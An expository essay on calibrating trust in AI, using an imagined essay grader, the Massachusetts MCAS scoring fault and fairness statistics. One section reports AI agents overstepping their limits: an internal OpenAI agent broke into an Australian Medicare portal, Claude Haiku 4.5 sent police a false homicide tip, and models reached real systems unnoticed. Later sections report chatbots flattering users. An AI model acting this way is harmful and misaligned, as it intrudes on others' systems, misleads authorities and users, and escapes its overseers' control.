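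An update that makes a system more accurate may still do harm, because people learn where a system goes wrong and adapt to it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied this learning with a game in which online workers inspected objects on an assembly line, helped by an AI called Marvin. Workers could accept Marvin's verdict, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 if it was wrong, or press a button to compute the right answer, which earned nothing.

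At those stakes, accepting a verdict pays on average only when Marvin is more than 80 per cent likely to be right. If Marvin were right on 80 objects out of 100, a worker who accepted every verdict would earn nothing overall, while one who accepted only the 80 correct verdicts would earn $3.20.

Workers saw the result of each choice, and on average they came closer to the best possible play as the game went on. In one worker's game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. She first learned to overrule it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She made most of her mistakes in about the first 45 rounds, before she worked out that the colour didn't matter. Workers did better when one rule described Marvin's errors than when two did, and they generally did worse when the objects had more features. The researchers left out the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, so most people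 may learn more slowly than these results suggest.

The worker's knowledge about small circles is useful only until Marvin changes. The same is true of what the teacher has learned, which is to re-mark handwritten essays and accept the grades on typed ones. Suppose that her re-marking is always right, and that the supplier releases a version that reads handwriting much better but grades typed essays worse.

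| Right grades out of 100 | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Typed essays (60) | 57 | 50 |
| Handwritten essays (40) | 23 | 38 |
| System alone | 80 | 88 |
| Teacher re-marks the handwritten essays | 97 | 90 |
| Teacher re-marks the typed essays instead | 83 | 98 |

The update makes the system 8 points more accurate, but it makes the final grades 7 points less accurate if the teacher keeps her old habit. She then re-marks the 40 essays that the system mostly gets right and passes ten wrong grades on the typed ones. She could get 98 right by re-marking the typed essays instead, but she would have to know about the change and re-mark 60 essays rather than 40. The update therefore harms the teacher because she had learned the system's weaknesses, while a careless colleague who accepts every grade benefits from it.

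Bansal and several of the same colleagues showed in a companion paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), that updating an AI to a more accurate version can lower the joint performance of person and AI if the new version makes errors where the old one did not. They also proposed measuring compatibility as the share of the old version's right answers that the new version still gets right. If the new essay grader repeats 71 of the 80 grades that the old one got right, its compatibility is 89 per cent. Developers can raise this figure by penalising new errors in training, though they may have to give up some accuracy.

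Few users would ask a supplier for a compatibility score, but a school can test compatibility itself by keeping a set of essays with agreed grades and running them through the system again after each update. It should check which essays the system graded correctly before the update but now gets wrong, as well as the new total of correct grades. If the supplier doesn't announce its updates, the school would have to repeat the test on a schedule.

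It is less certain that a teacher would learn the system's pattern of errors. Workers in the game found out at once whether Marvin was right, but she seldom finds out whether her system is. If she never learned the old pattern, an update can't mislead her in this way, but she was already missing errors that she could have caught.

### How long errors stay hidden

Even a well-tested system will have faults, so operational trust also depends on how quickly people find and report them. Two incidents in 2026 show how long this can take. Both happened during AI developers' own tests or internal work, so they are evidence about the developers' monitoring but little evidence of how reliably their released products do ordinary tasks.

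On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after looking back through past runs.
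- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours after the email arrived, the agency's staff noticed it.
- The news took nine days from the email to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator.

OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. The Australian prime minister complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). The dates support that complaint, since 83 days passed before OpenAI told anyone in the government. It took about 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to report it, and the news then took nine days to move through the government. Faster reporting by OpenAI would have shortened only the 29 days between finding the incident and reporting it.

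The second incident began on 18 July, when Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police were unaware of it until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) gives the date they were told as 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam in the website's records and nobody had forwarded it to detectives. A more convincing tip might have wasted detectives' time for weeks before anyone could tell them where it came from.

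Developers can also miss incidents they are looking for. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 records of its models' work and found three cases in which a model had gained access to real systems. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes a fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic missed and which came to light only after a wider search. Under the European Union's AI Act, the deadline for reporting a serious incident with a high-risk system runs from when the provider becomes aware of it, so a company that is slow to look can report late and still meet the deadline.

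Delay matters because a fault keeps doing damage until somebody finds it. If several schools together send 300 essays a week to the same grader, and a faulty update adds 10 wrong grades per 100 essays, finding the fault within a week limits the damage to about 30 grades. Finding it after 12 weeks leaves about 360 wrong grades, many of them already in school reports.

Delay also makes a system's record look better than it is. In early August, anyone outside the two companies who looked for reports of these incidents would have found none. A lack of reports is good evidence only about a period long enough ago for reports to have come in, so the last few months of any record deserve the least weight. A company that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds may also look worse than one that never searches, so counting disclosed incidents is a poor way to rank suppliers unless one knows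 how thoroughly each one searched.

### How users readjust after a failure

When a failure becomes known, users ought to lower their trust by the right amount and in the right places, then raise it again once there is evidence that the problem has been fixed. Researchers know little about whether they do. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a review of studies on AI advice in risky settings, found that relatively few had measured what people did after a system got worse. Across the studies it covers, people who reported less trust didn't consistently rely on the system less.

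That needn't be a mistake, since a teacher who thinks less of the grader may have no other way to finish her marking. People reacted too strongly to visible errors in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments but too weakly in Anthis and colleagues'. Those experiments took place in a single session with a system that didn't change, so they can't show how people respond over months to an outage, a repair and a second outage.

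Bansal and colleagues' game suggests how people misjudge which cases a fault affects. The worker who at first overruled Marvin only on small red circles had drawn too narrow a lesson, while overruling it on all small shapes would have been too broad. Waymo's passengers could make either mistake after the ban. The incidents are a reason to doubt how the cars handle roadworks, including on city streets, where Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week. They are a much weaker reason to doubt how well the cars avoid pedestrians.

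Deciding when to trust a repaired system again is harder, because a quiet period may only mean that the conditions for failure haven't come up. After Waymo's freeway rides resumed in July, a million miles without incident would have been weak evidence that the repair worked if the cars had met few construction closures. Renewed trust should depend on how many times the system has faced the same conditions since the repair.

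Suppose the essay grader had been dropping the last page of long scanned essays, and the supplier says it has fixed the fault. Checking short essays would not test the fix, because the fault occurred in long ones. If the teacher checks 60 long scans and finds that the grader read every page, the fault could still plausibly affect up to 5 per cent of long scans.

### Whether users can judge this alone

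A teacher can test consistency by herself and local accuracy with help from colleagues. She can't see whether the supplier's staff monitor the system, whether outsiders can access the essays, or what has gone wrong at other schools. She is also likely to miss rare faults. If the system badly misreads 1 essay in 200, a teacher who checks 30 essays has a 14 per cent chance of finding a misread one. If twenty teachers check 30 each, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of them will, but this helps only if somebody collects their findings.

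Waymo's passengers are in the same position. A passenger who gets home safely learns almost nothing about how the cars handle construction closures, while the DMV could compare several incidents with those in May and order a halt.

Even specialists struggle to assess safety without the right records. The IIHS researchers had reports of 736 crashes on public roads in which automated driving was switched on. Judging case by case, they decided that 22 per cent were serious enough that a human driver would probably have told the police. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because American rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Without mileage figures, neither researchers nor passengers can calculate how often the other companies' cars crash. IIHS's president, David Harkey, concluded that the present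 system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

So ordinary users can't calibrate operational trust alone. They have to depend on regulators, auditors and suppliers' own disclosures, but people can overtrust an auditor too. An inspection certificate deserves little weight if it covers last year's version, or if the auditor saw only what the supplier chose to show. Public bodies can also be slow, as the nine days in Canberra show. An auditor who has access to fault records and the power to stop a system gives users better grounds for trust than one who can only publish an opinion.

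Institutions can't catch every fault, however. No regulator will test the essay grader on one school's handwriting, and the first sign of a fault may be a teacher's report of an odd grade. Suppliers could help teachers spot faults by being open about what their systems can't do. Reimer argues that driverless-car companies would earn more trust if they admitted their cars' limitations, including how often they depend on remote staff for help. When signing a contract, a school can also ask for terms such as notice before each update and a deadline for reporting faults that runs from when they occurred, so that the supplier also bears the consequences of slow detection.

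## Ethical trust: whether the system treats people acceptably

A school could buy an essay grader that agrees closely with experienced markers and never breaks down, then discover that the supplier sells pupils' essays to advertisers. Parents would have been wrong to trust the supplier with their children's writing, even though the grades are still accurate and teachers were right to trust them.

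Now suppose a charity builds a grader for schools that can't afford extra marking. The charity deletes each essay once the grade is out, tells pupils how to appeal, and has checked that the grader makes mistakes equally often for every group. But the grader gets 40 per cent of grades wrong. Schools shouldn't use it, even though the charity means well and treats pupils alike. There would also be an ethical problem if the charity knew about the errors and kept offering the grader for final exams without mentioning them.

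Ethical trust concerns the purposes of the people who build and run a system, its fairness to different groups, privacy, honesty towards users, and whether anyone is accountable for harm. A system can be highly accurate and still fail on any of these.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Many philosophers would say that the teacher can't trust the grader itself, however good it is. People rely on a microwave to heat their food, but they don't trust it the way they trust a friend. On the usual philosophical view, trust is reliance plus something else. For Annette Baier (1986), that something was goodwill. Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes her description of trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Other philosophers look to commitments or obligations. A colleague who promises to mark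 half the essays and doesn't bother lets the teacher down by breaking a commitment, which a faulty printer can't do.

Software has no goodwill and makes no commitments, so Mark Ryan and others conclude that people can rely on it but not trust it. Thomas Metzinger dismissed talk of trustworthy AI as "conceptual nonsense". Freiman (2022) explains in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* that critics of the phrase often draw on decades of philosophical work on trust.

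The objection also matters in practice, because people who speak of the grader as a trustworthy agent may blame it for an unfair mark and forget the supplier who built it and the head teacher who bought it. Everett and colleagues report that some critics call this "agency laundering", and that people in a simulated drone strike task felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI assisted them. A teacher who approves a grade the system proposed may also feel less responsible for it.

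One reply is that people do treat AI systems as social agents, regardless of what philosophers think. Everett and colleagues cite a study in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This shows that trust in AI is a real attitude that psychologists can study, but the attitude may not make sense, because people could be wrong about what software is.

Another reply is that the trust is in the people behind the system. A supplier can promise not to sell essays, keep or break that promise, and pay damages if it breaks it. This is consistent with the philosophers' point about software and still explains why the parent feels betrayed rather than just inconvenienced. It also fits most of what ethical trust covers, since software doesn't decide who buys the essays. A company isn't a person either, and its policy may change when its owners do, but others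 can hold it to its commitments.

Ferrario challenges the assumption behind the objection. Philosophers haven't agreed on what turns reliance into trust even between people, so it is odd to rule out trust in machines on the basis of any one account. Relying on someone's goodwill isn't enough for trust. In Richard Holton's example, a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill but doesn't trust the victim. Goodwill may not be necessary either, because people at work often trust a colleague for competence alone.

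Ferrario therefore starts from reliance on AI, which should be appropriate, efficient and based on what the system can actually do. Trust is then a property of this reliance, roughly how little monitoring it needs. A teacher who accepts sound grades after a glance relies on the grader with more trust than one who rereads every essay. This definition makes trust in AI measurable without attributing motives to software. It works well for accuracy, but Ferrario deliberately leaves out goodwill and moral qualities. A parent may never have monitored the supplier at all, and monitoring less isn't the same as believing the supplier will treat a child decently.

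Even if "trust" is the wrong word for the teacher's attitude to the grading software, she still needs to know whether it grades fairly and whether the supplier keeps its promises.

### Fairness measures that conflict

There are several things to count when measuring fairness between groups, which makes this part of ethical trust harder to calibrate than it looks. It seems the easiest part because a school can count errors for each group.

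Suppose the grader marks 200 essays as pass or fail. Half are by pupils who grew up speaking English and half by pupils who learned it late. Experienced markers have also marked all the essays, and for now we assume their verdicts are correct.

| | Grew up with English | Learned English late |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 100 | 100 |
| Essays that deserve a pass | 80 | 50 |
| Good essays wrongly failed | 16 of 80 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
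| Weak essays wrongly passed | 4 of 20 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Essays the system passes | 68 | 50 |
| Fails that are wrong | 16 of 32 (50%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

The grader is fair by one common measure, because in each group it wrongly fails a fifth of the good essays and wrongly passes a fifth of the weak ones. But it doesn't meet demographic parity, which *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (Claure, Candon and colleagues, 2024) describes as giving positive predictions to groups at a similar rate. The grader passes 68 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other.

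Better accuracy wouldn't remove the conflict. A grader that made no mistakes would pass 80 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other, which is further from parity. To reach equal pass rates, the supplier would have to make the grader pass some weak essays by late learners or fail some good essays by the other group.

The last row of the table gives a third measure, how often a fail is wrong. Half the fails are wrong in one group and a fifth in the other, although the error rates are identical. The group with more good essays has more that the system can wrongly fail and fewer weak ones that it can rightly fail. The same effect made a detector's flags less reliable when few essays were AI-written. Whenever groups differ in the share of essays that deserve a pass, equal error rates above zero will make fails more reliable for one group than for the other.

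This can make a sensible checking routine unfair. If the teacher has time to reread only 32 of the 82 failed essays, she will correct the most errors by rereading all the fails of pupils who grew up with English. She would find 16 wrong fails there, compared with about 6 if she reread 32 of the late learners' fails. But she would introduce a bias that the grader didn't have, because 10 late learners would still have wrong fails and nobody in the first group would.

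The measure the school should use depends on why the groups differ, which the table doesn't show. If the exam certifies written English, a gap in pass rates may be what it's meant to reveal. If it tests history, and late learners lose marks for grammar, the gap is a reason to change the marking scheme.

It also can't reveal bias in the markers. Suppose 60 of the late learners' essays deserved a pass and the markers unfairly failed 10 of them. A grader that copied the markers perfectly would have an error rate of zero for both groups, but it would unfairly fail the same 10 essays. A school that suspects bias could ask markers to grade typed copies without names, or have a second panel judge the argument separately from the grammar.

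The error rate for each group is also less certain than the overall rate, because each group has fewer essays. The grader wrongly failed 10 of the 50 good essays by late learners, so its true rate of wrong fails for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 33 per cent. The school shouldn't conclude from this one test that the grader treats the groups equally.

### What can be calibrated

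Ethical trust can be partly calibrated, because each of its components includes facts that somebody could check as well as a standard that people may reasonably dispute.

| | What someone can check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | How the supplier makes money from the system | Whether saving teachers' time is a good enough reason to use it |
| Fairness | Pass rates and error rates for each group | Which rates should be equal |
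| Privacy | What the supplier keeps, for how long, and who receives it | Which uses of a pupil's essay are acceptable |
| Honesty | Whether comments match the essay, and whether the supplier discloses known faults | How far encouragement can go before it misleads |
| Responsibility | Who must correct a wrong grade, and by when | How to divide blame between teacher, school and supplier |

Two teachers can know the same facts about a supplier and still disagree about whether it treats people acceptably. One may accept that the supplier uses anonymous essays to improve the grader, while the other thinks it should ask parents first. Neither has made an error, but each can still trust the supplier too much by her own standard. The second teacher would do so if she believed that the supplier asks parents when it doesn't. It therefore makes sense to call ethical trust calibrated only relative to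 a stated standard.

The school also can't judge privacy the way it measures an error rate, because even a thousand fair grades are no evidence of whether the supplier sells the essays. The school has to look at what the supplier could do with the essays and what it would lose by breaking its word. If the grader runs on the school's own computers and sends nothing out, the school has to take much less on faith. A promise in a contract, with a penalty and a right to inspect, is better evidence than the same promise on a website.

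Ethical trust depends partly on what data is used for, because people who accept one use may object to another. Parents who let a supplier read their child's essay to grade it haven't agreed to let it use the essay to judge the child's mood or sell her revision guides. A security test would not reveal the problem, because the text is the same and nobody has stolen it.

People's own sense of fairness is a weak substitute for these checks. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) divides this sense into whether people think they got enough information about a decision, whether they think the process was fair, and whether the outcome seems appropriate overall. A grader could have equal error rates and still seem unfair to a pupil who never learned how it reached her mark. However, the same paper cites a study in which people recognized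 fairer algorithms as fairer and trusted them more.

But the people judging a system may benefit from it. Everett and colleagues cite research in which people were less likely to see an AI's unfair decision as unjust when they benefited from it. Other participants trusted self-driving cars that protect their passengers more than cars that protect pedestrians. The essay grader saves the teacher an evening's work, while an unfair mark harms the pupil. If a school asks only its teachers whether the system is fair, this benefit may bias their answers.

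### How much morality matters to trust

People's trust in an AI system depends on how well they think it works and how moral they think it is. Everett and colleagues describe a study of 20 AI systems in which ratings of performance and morality were each linked to overall trust. Performance was the stronger indicator for some systems, such as Google Maps, and morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones. In a separate meta-analysis, performance predicted trust in all five categories of AI studied, but more strongly for general algorithms and automated vehicles than for chatbots and social robots.

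These are correlations, so they don't establish that moral judgements cause the distrust. Someone may call killer drones immoral because they already fear them. Still, the pattern is plausible. Few people object to finding the quickest way home, so their trust in a map depends on whether it works. But people object to killer drones because they kill, so a more accurate drone may worry them more.

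An essay grader probably falls somewhere in between, and where it falls may depend on who is judging. A teacher with 120 essays to mark may think mainly about accuracy, and a parent about fairness and data. Improving the grader's accuracy could then win over the teacher without changing the parent's mind.

The weights describe how people form trust, but they may be a poor guide to how people should form it. For example, a map app could collect and sell data about its users' movements, and people who judge the app almost entirely on its directions would be slow to notice.

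### Guessing one quality from the other

People often know much more about how well a system works than about how it treats people, so they may guess at the latter. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett report nine experiments with 3,895 participants on whether people infer an AI's morality from its intelligence. In one, participants read that experts had rated either a fictional AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom as extremely high or very low in intelligence. Participants expected both the AI and the man to be more moral when they were rated as highly intelligent. They also expected a more moral AI or person to be more intelligent.

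Myers and Everett tested whether participants only meant that a clever AI would understand moral rules better. They defined intelligence narrowly, as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and asked separately about moral competence, such as knowing the rules and predicting harm, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and be fair. Participants rated a character of very low intelligence, read about a breakthrough that made it vastly more intelligent, and rated it again. The table shows roughly how far the ratings rose on a seven-point scale.

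| | OmegaAI | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Moral motivation | 1.75 | 0.8 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The rise in Tom's trustworthiness could be due to chance. The rise in OmegaAI's motivation is the most worrying result, because nothing in the story gave the AI better aims, and a system that is good at achieving goals is also good at achieving bad ones.

The inference is sometimes right in practice. Myers and Everett point to evidence that more capable AI models now tend to match human moral judgements more closely, but they attribute this largely to the effort developers put into safety training. Someone who assumes that a capable model will behave well could be right about many current systems but badly wrong about a capable model whose developer skipped that training.

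The experiments may exaggerate how strongly people make this inference. Participants rated OmegaAI's morality knowing almost nothing about it except how intelligent it was. A teacher who has read the supplier's contract has better evidence. The questions also concerned the AI's own motives, so we can only suspect that people would make the same inference about a supplier's handling of data from accurate grades.

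Flattery raises both performance trust and moral trust. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable for some participants, and as unreasonable and unacceptable for others. People gave the agreeable chatbot 8 per cent higher scores for performance trust, on items such as "capable" and "consistent", and 9 per cent higher scores for moral trust, on items such as "truthful" and "has integrity". In a second experiment, 804 people read a chatbot's reply to an imagined conflict, and both scores were 6 per cent higher when the reply was agreeable.

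The agreeable chatbot also left people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet some of its users called it "objective" and "fair", and its users mentioned objectivity about as often as users of the critical chatbot did. They were judging its honesty partly by whether it took their side. The live experiment compared an agreeable chatbot with one told to find fault, so some of the difference may come from people disliking unfair criticism. A balanced chatbot might have lost less trust than the critical one.

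Ordinary chatbots flatter people without being told to. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on posts from an online forum whose users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. They published the research in *Science* in 2026, reporting three experiments with 2,405 participants in all.

Unfair treatment may also lower trust in a machine's performance. Claure and colleagues cite earlier research in which people tended to trust a robot less when it gave them less support, and note that such research has mostly looked at performance trust. This lower trust isn't necessarily a mistake, since a robot that spends its time helping someone else is performing badly for the person it neglects.

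However, good performance doesn't raise every kind of trust. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), a paper on human-robot interaction, cites a study in which a robot's competence raised trust based on evidence of its abilities but not trust based on an emotional bond. This doesn't contradict Myers and Everett's result, because an emotional bond isn't the same as a belief that the machine is fair.

The risk for the school is that people will treat a good accuracy report as settling questions nobody has investigated, such as whether the grader is fair. If teachers rate the grader as both accurate and fair, their fairness rating may mostly reflect how accurate they think it is.

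### Labels for trustworthy AI

A label could spare teachers and parents from having to guess. The best-known attempt to define one is the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, from 2019, which say that such AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines set out principles, but they don't define trust or explain how people form it, as Theo Lynn notes in TrustLAB's *Is it time for a unified approach to trust and AI?*

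Critics think the label itself can create unearned trust. Everett and colleagues quote the charge that guidelines like these are "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". They compare certification badges with greenwashing, in which companies make their products look less harmful to the environment than they are. Kara reports the complaint that "trustworthiness" has come to include every good intention, and asks what happens when the values it includes conflict. The fairness example shows that they do conflict. A supplier could truthfully advertise the grader as "fair" because its error rates are equal, and a parent might take this to mean that late learners pass as often as everyone else.

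The phrase is worth keeping if it has a definite meaning. *Keep Trusting*, a philosophical paper, proposes using it for the ethically relevant and value-laden aspects of how people design and use AI. Standards and audits could then state what a system must do to qualify. "Fair" is too vague to test, but an auditor with enough essays can check whether a system wrongly fails good essays by late learners at most 2 percentage points more often than other good essays.

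How much a label should raise trust depends on how often bad systems get it. Suppose there are 100 graders and 50 of them meet a privacy standard. A strict auditor labels 45 of those 50 and mistakenly labels 5 of the others, so a labelled grader has a 90 per cent chance of meeting the standard. A trade association gives its label to every supplier that fills in a form, and all 100 do, so its label leaves the chance at 50 per cent. The two labels might look equally official on a supplier's website, so a school should ask how many applicants each scheme has turned down.

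Even a strict audit depends on who chose the standard. Mehrotra and colleagues conclude from their review that trustworthiness is a contested concept, shaped by those with the power to define it. Suppliers who write the standard can pick a fairness measure that their products already pass. If schools, parents and pupils help to write it, the choice between equal error rates and equal pass rates is at least made openly, and people who disagree with that choice know what the label means.

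No label can settle whether a school should use AI for marking at all. Everett and colleagues argue that even if a company's AI could teach and grade as well as human teachers, it wouldn't automatically follow that schools should aim to replace them with it. A parent may accept that the grader is accurate, dependable and fair, and still want a teacher to read what her child has written.

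## Judging one essay-grading system on all three dimensions

A school that wants AI to mark essays has to judge the specific product it is offered. In the supplier's test, the imaginary grader did much better on typed essays than on handwritten ones. The school can learn what else to look for from Massachusetts, where a real automated system marks essays in the state's tests, the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS).

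According to *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a guide from the Massachusetts education department (DESE), trained people first mark thousands of essays. The automated system uses these as examples, and DESE's contractor tests it on other essays that people have marked. In grades 3 to 8 (roughly ages 8 to 14), the computer gives each essay its first score and a person checks 10 per cent of them. In grade 10, every essay gets one score from the computer and one from a person.

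### Agreement with human markers

The usual test of performance is to have the system and an experienced marker grade the same essays, then count how often they agree. This count can flatter a system when most essays deserve the same result. Suppose the grader and a marker agree on 84 of 100 pass-or-fail verdicts. If each of them passes half the essays, they would agree on 50 by chance, so 84 is a good result. If each passes 90, they would agree on 82 by chance, and 84 is hardly better. Cohen's kappa, a standard agreement statistic, corrects for this:

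kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the grader and the second marker agree on 84 per cent of essays, kappa is 0.68 when each passes half the essays and 0.11 when each passes 90 per cent. In the second case, a grader that passed every essay would agree with the second marker 90 per cent of the time but have a kappa of zero.

For scores on a scale, the size of a disagreement matters too. MCAS essays in grades 3 to 5 can earn up to four points for ideas and three for correct English, seven in all. A machine that gives a 5 where a person gave a 6 has done less harm than one that gives a 0. Researchers therefore often use quadratic weighted kappa, which counts the square of each difference:

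weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference ÷ average squared difference under random pairing)

Two graders can each agree exactly with the marker on 80 of 100 essays and have different weighted kappas. If pairing the grader's and marker's scores at random would give an average squared difference of 6 in both cases, a grader that is one point out on the other 20 essays has a weighted kappa of 0.97, while one that is three points out on them has a weighted kappa of 0.70.

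None of these statistics shows whether the machine or the marker is right when they disagree, and human markers also disagree with each other. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *REC-CBM*, attribute human markers' disagreements to subjective judgement, ambiguous answers and overlapping marking criteria. One marker may treat a muddled paragraph as weak organisation and another as weak ideas. Massachusetts trains its scorers on each question and bars anyone who twice fails to score a set of qualifying answers accurately. Even so, it has two people score every written answer in high school mathematics and science.

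Human disagreement limits how well any system can score on these tests. If two markers each give the right pass-or-fail verdict 85 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on about 75 per cent of essays. A perfect grader would agree with each of them on only 85 per cent. The school should therefore have two people mark the test essays separately, and report how often they agree with each other alongside how often the machine agrees with them.

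Recent studies of AI grading offer only indirect evidence about essays. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to mark short explanations of what computer code does. They picked questions on which the grader had been more than 80 per cent accurate, and aimed to test it on at least 20 real answers to each. Twenty answers is a small sample, since a grader that gets 17 of them right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 64 to 95 per cent. In an earlier evaluation that they cite, GPT-4 was 86 per cent accurate, no better than a simple statistical model based on which words an answer contained.

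Riahi, Storozhevykh and Cateté (2026), in *Humanizing AI Grading*, had ChatGPT re-mark students' final programming projects using the teaching assistants' rubric. The paper gives examples of disagreement but no agreement rate. In one, the AI and the assistant interpreted "major mechanic" differently. In others, the AI gave full points where the assistant had taken some off, or the reverse. One student reported that the AI gave their project 29 out of 68 and listed several features as missing that the student said were there. An AI and a person can evidently interpret the same rubric differently, and essay rubrics leave at least as much open to interpretation.

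Zhao and colleagues argue that accuracy isn't enough, because teachers need to see why an answer got its score and to step in when the reason is bad. Their system, REC-CBM, first scores an answer on each criterion in the rubric. It then adjusts those scores, giving less weight to criteria whose scores seem noisy and using related criteria to correct each other's scores. It calculates the final grade from the adjusted scores alone. A teacher can change a criterion's score and see how the grade changes.

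This makes the explanation of the last step faithful, unlike a comment that a chatbot writes to justify a grade. Zhao and colleagues report that the system grades better than both opaque and transparent alternatives. But the step from the essay to the criterion scores is still hard to inspect. The system could give a low score for "organisation" because of poor spelling, and the teacher would see only the low score.

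### The mis-scored essays in Massachusetts

In the summer of 2025, the Massachusetts system scored about 1,400 of 750,000 essays wrongly, as Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). An elementary school teacher in Lowell noticed in mid-July that some scores didn't fit the essays and told the principal and the district. The district's assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, re-marked three of the essays. Two scores were off, one by one point and the other by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6. The testing contractor, Cognia, had the affected essays rescored, and DESE says the problem was over by early August.

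DESE described the cause only as a temporary technical issue, so outsiders can't judge whether it is likely to happen again. DESE also said that the problem affected one or two students' scores, on average, in each of 145 districts, which is hard to reconcile with the total of 1,400 essays, or almost ten per district.

This fault would barely have changed the agreement statistics. Under the assumptions above, the statewide weighted kappa would have fallen by only about 0.01 even if all 1,400 scores had been wrong by six points. A grader can therefore have an excellent performance score and still give a child a zero for good work.

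The human checks were a weak safeguard for the same reason. If the fault struck at random among essays subject to the 10 per cent check, people would have reread about 140 of the 1,400. Those 140 would have been among tens of thousands of checks, many of which turn up ordinary differences of opinion. DESE says it learned of the problem during the weeks when districts can report errors in preliminary results. Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking one essay in ten may not be enough for high-stakes results. If the share had been doubled, people would have reread about 140 more of the affected essays, and more than 1,100 would still have gone unread. Having someone read every essay that scored zero would probably have been more useful.

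A second automated run might have helped as well. If the fault was temporary, scoring the same essays again after it had passed would have changed the bad scores, and people would have needed to read only the essays whose scores moved. (This wouldn't work if the fault had damaged the stored essays themselves.)

The school can also use repeated runs to find out whether the grader's errors are easy to reduce. Suppose the grader is right on 80 per cent of pass-or-fail verdicts and its errors vary at random from run to run. Taking the majority verdict of three runs would raise its accuracy to about 90 per cent. If it makes the same mistakes every time, as it may with bad handwriting, its accuracy stays at 80 per cent however many times the school runs it.

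### Groups of pupils and routes of appeal

A gap in accuracy becomes an ethical problem when it disadvantages particular pupils. In the supplier's test, the system graded 13 of 40 handwritten essays too low but only 1 of 60 typed ones, which makes the error almost 20 times as likely for handwritten work. If the pupils who write by hand are mostly those without a computer at home, they receive most of these low grades. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Intelligent Education*, point out that educational decisions often have long-term and cumulative effects. A low grade at age 13 can lead to a lower set, an easier syllabus and a worse exam result at 16.

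To check for bias by language background, the school should look at differences between the machine's scores and the markers', since average scores alone may reflect real differences in the essays. Suppose essays by late learners of English average 4.0 points from experienced markers and 3.7 from the grader, while everyone else's average 4.5 from both. The gap between the groups has grown from 0.5 to 0.8 points, and the grader is responsible for the extra 0.3. (This assumes that the markers were fair, and the school would still have to choose among fairness measures that conflict.)

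Such a check requires the school to know which pupils learned English late, and collecting that information intrudes on their privacy. Grammatikos, Anagnostopoulou and colleagues, in *Towards Trustworthy AI in STEM Education*, describe a school platform that holds no demographic data. They say this automatically eliminates direct discrimination by protected characteristics, but accept that the system may still favour certain ways of expressing an answer. Without demographic data, nobody can measure whether this favours some groups over others. To run the check while limiting the loss of privacy, a school could keep the language records itself and give the supplier only numbered essays.

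Appeals can correct some unfair grades if the pupil finds out in time. In Massachusetts, districts see preliminary results and have a limited period to report errors. Errors reported after that period won't be corrected in the student's individual report or the official results, according to Massachusetts DESE's 2026 schedule. Families usually get the full reports in the autumn, so the child with the zero depended on a teacher who compared the essays with the scores in July.

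Appeals also correct only one kind of error, marks that are too low. Orgill and colleagues cite an experiment in which Li and others planted mistakes in an automated grader's marks. Students were less likely to suspect a mistake when the grader marked a wrong answer correct, and these mistakes harmed their learning. Some pupils who spot an unfair grade may not appeal. Suppose the grader wrongly fails ten pupils in each of two groups, and eight appeal in the first group but only two in the second. If every appeal succeeds, two pupils in the first group and eight in the second will still have a wrong fail, although the grader treated the groups alike. The school could avoid this by having a teacher reread every failed essay, whether or not the pupil appeals.

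### What students think of an AI grader

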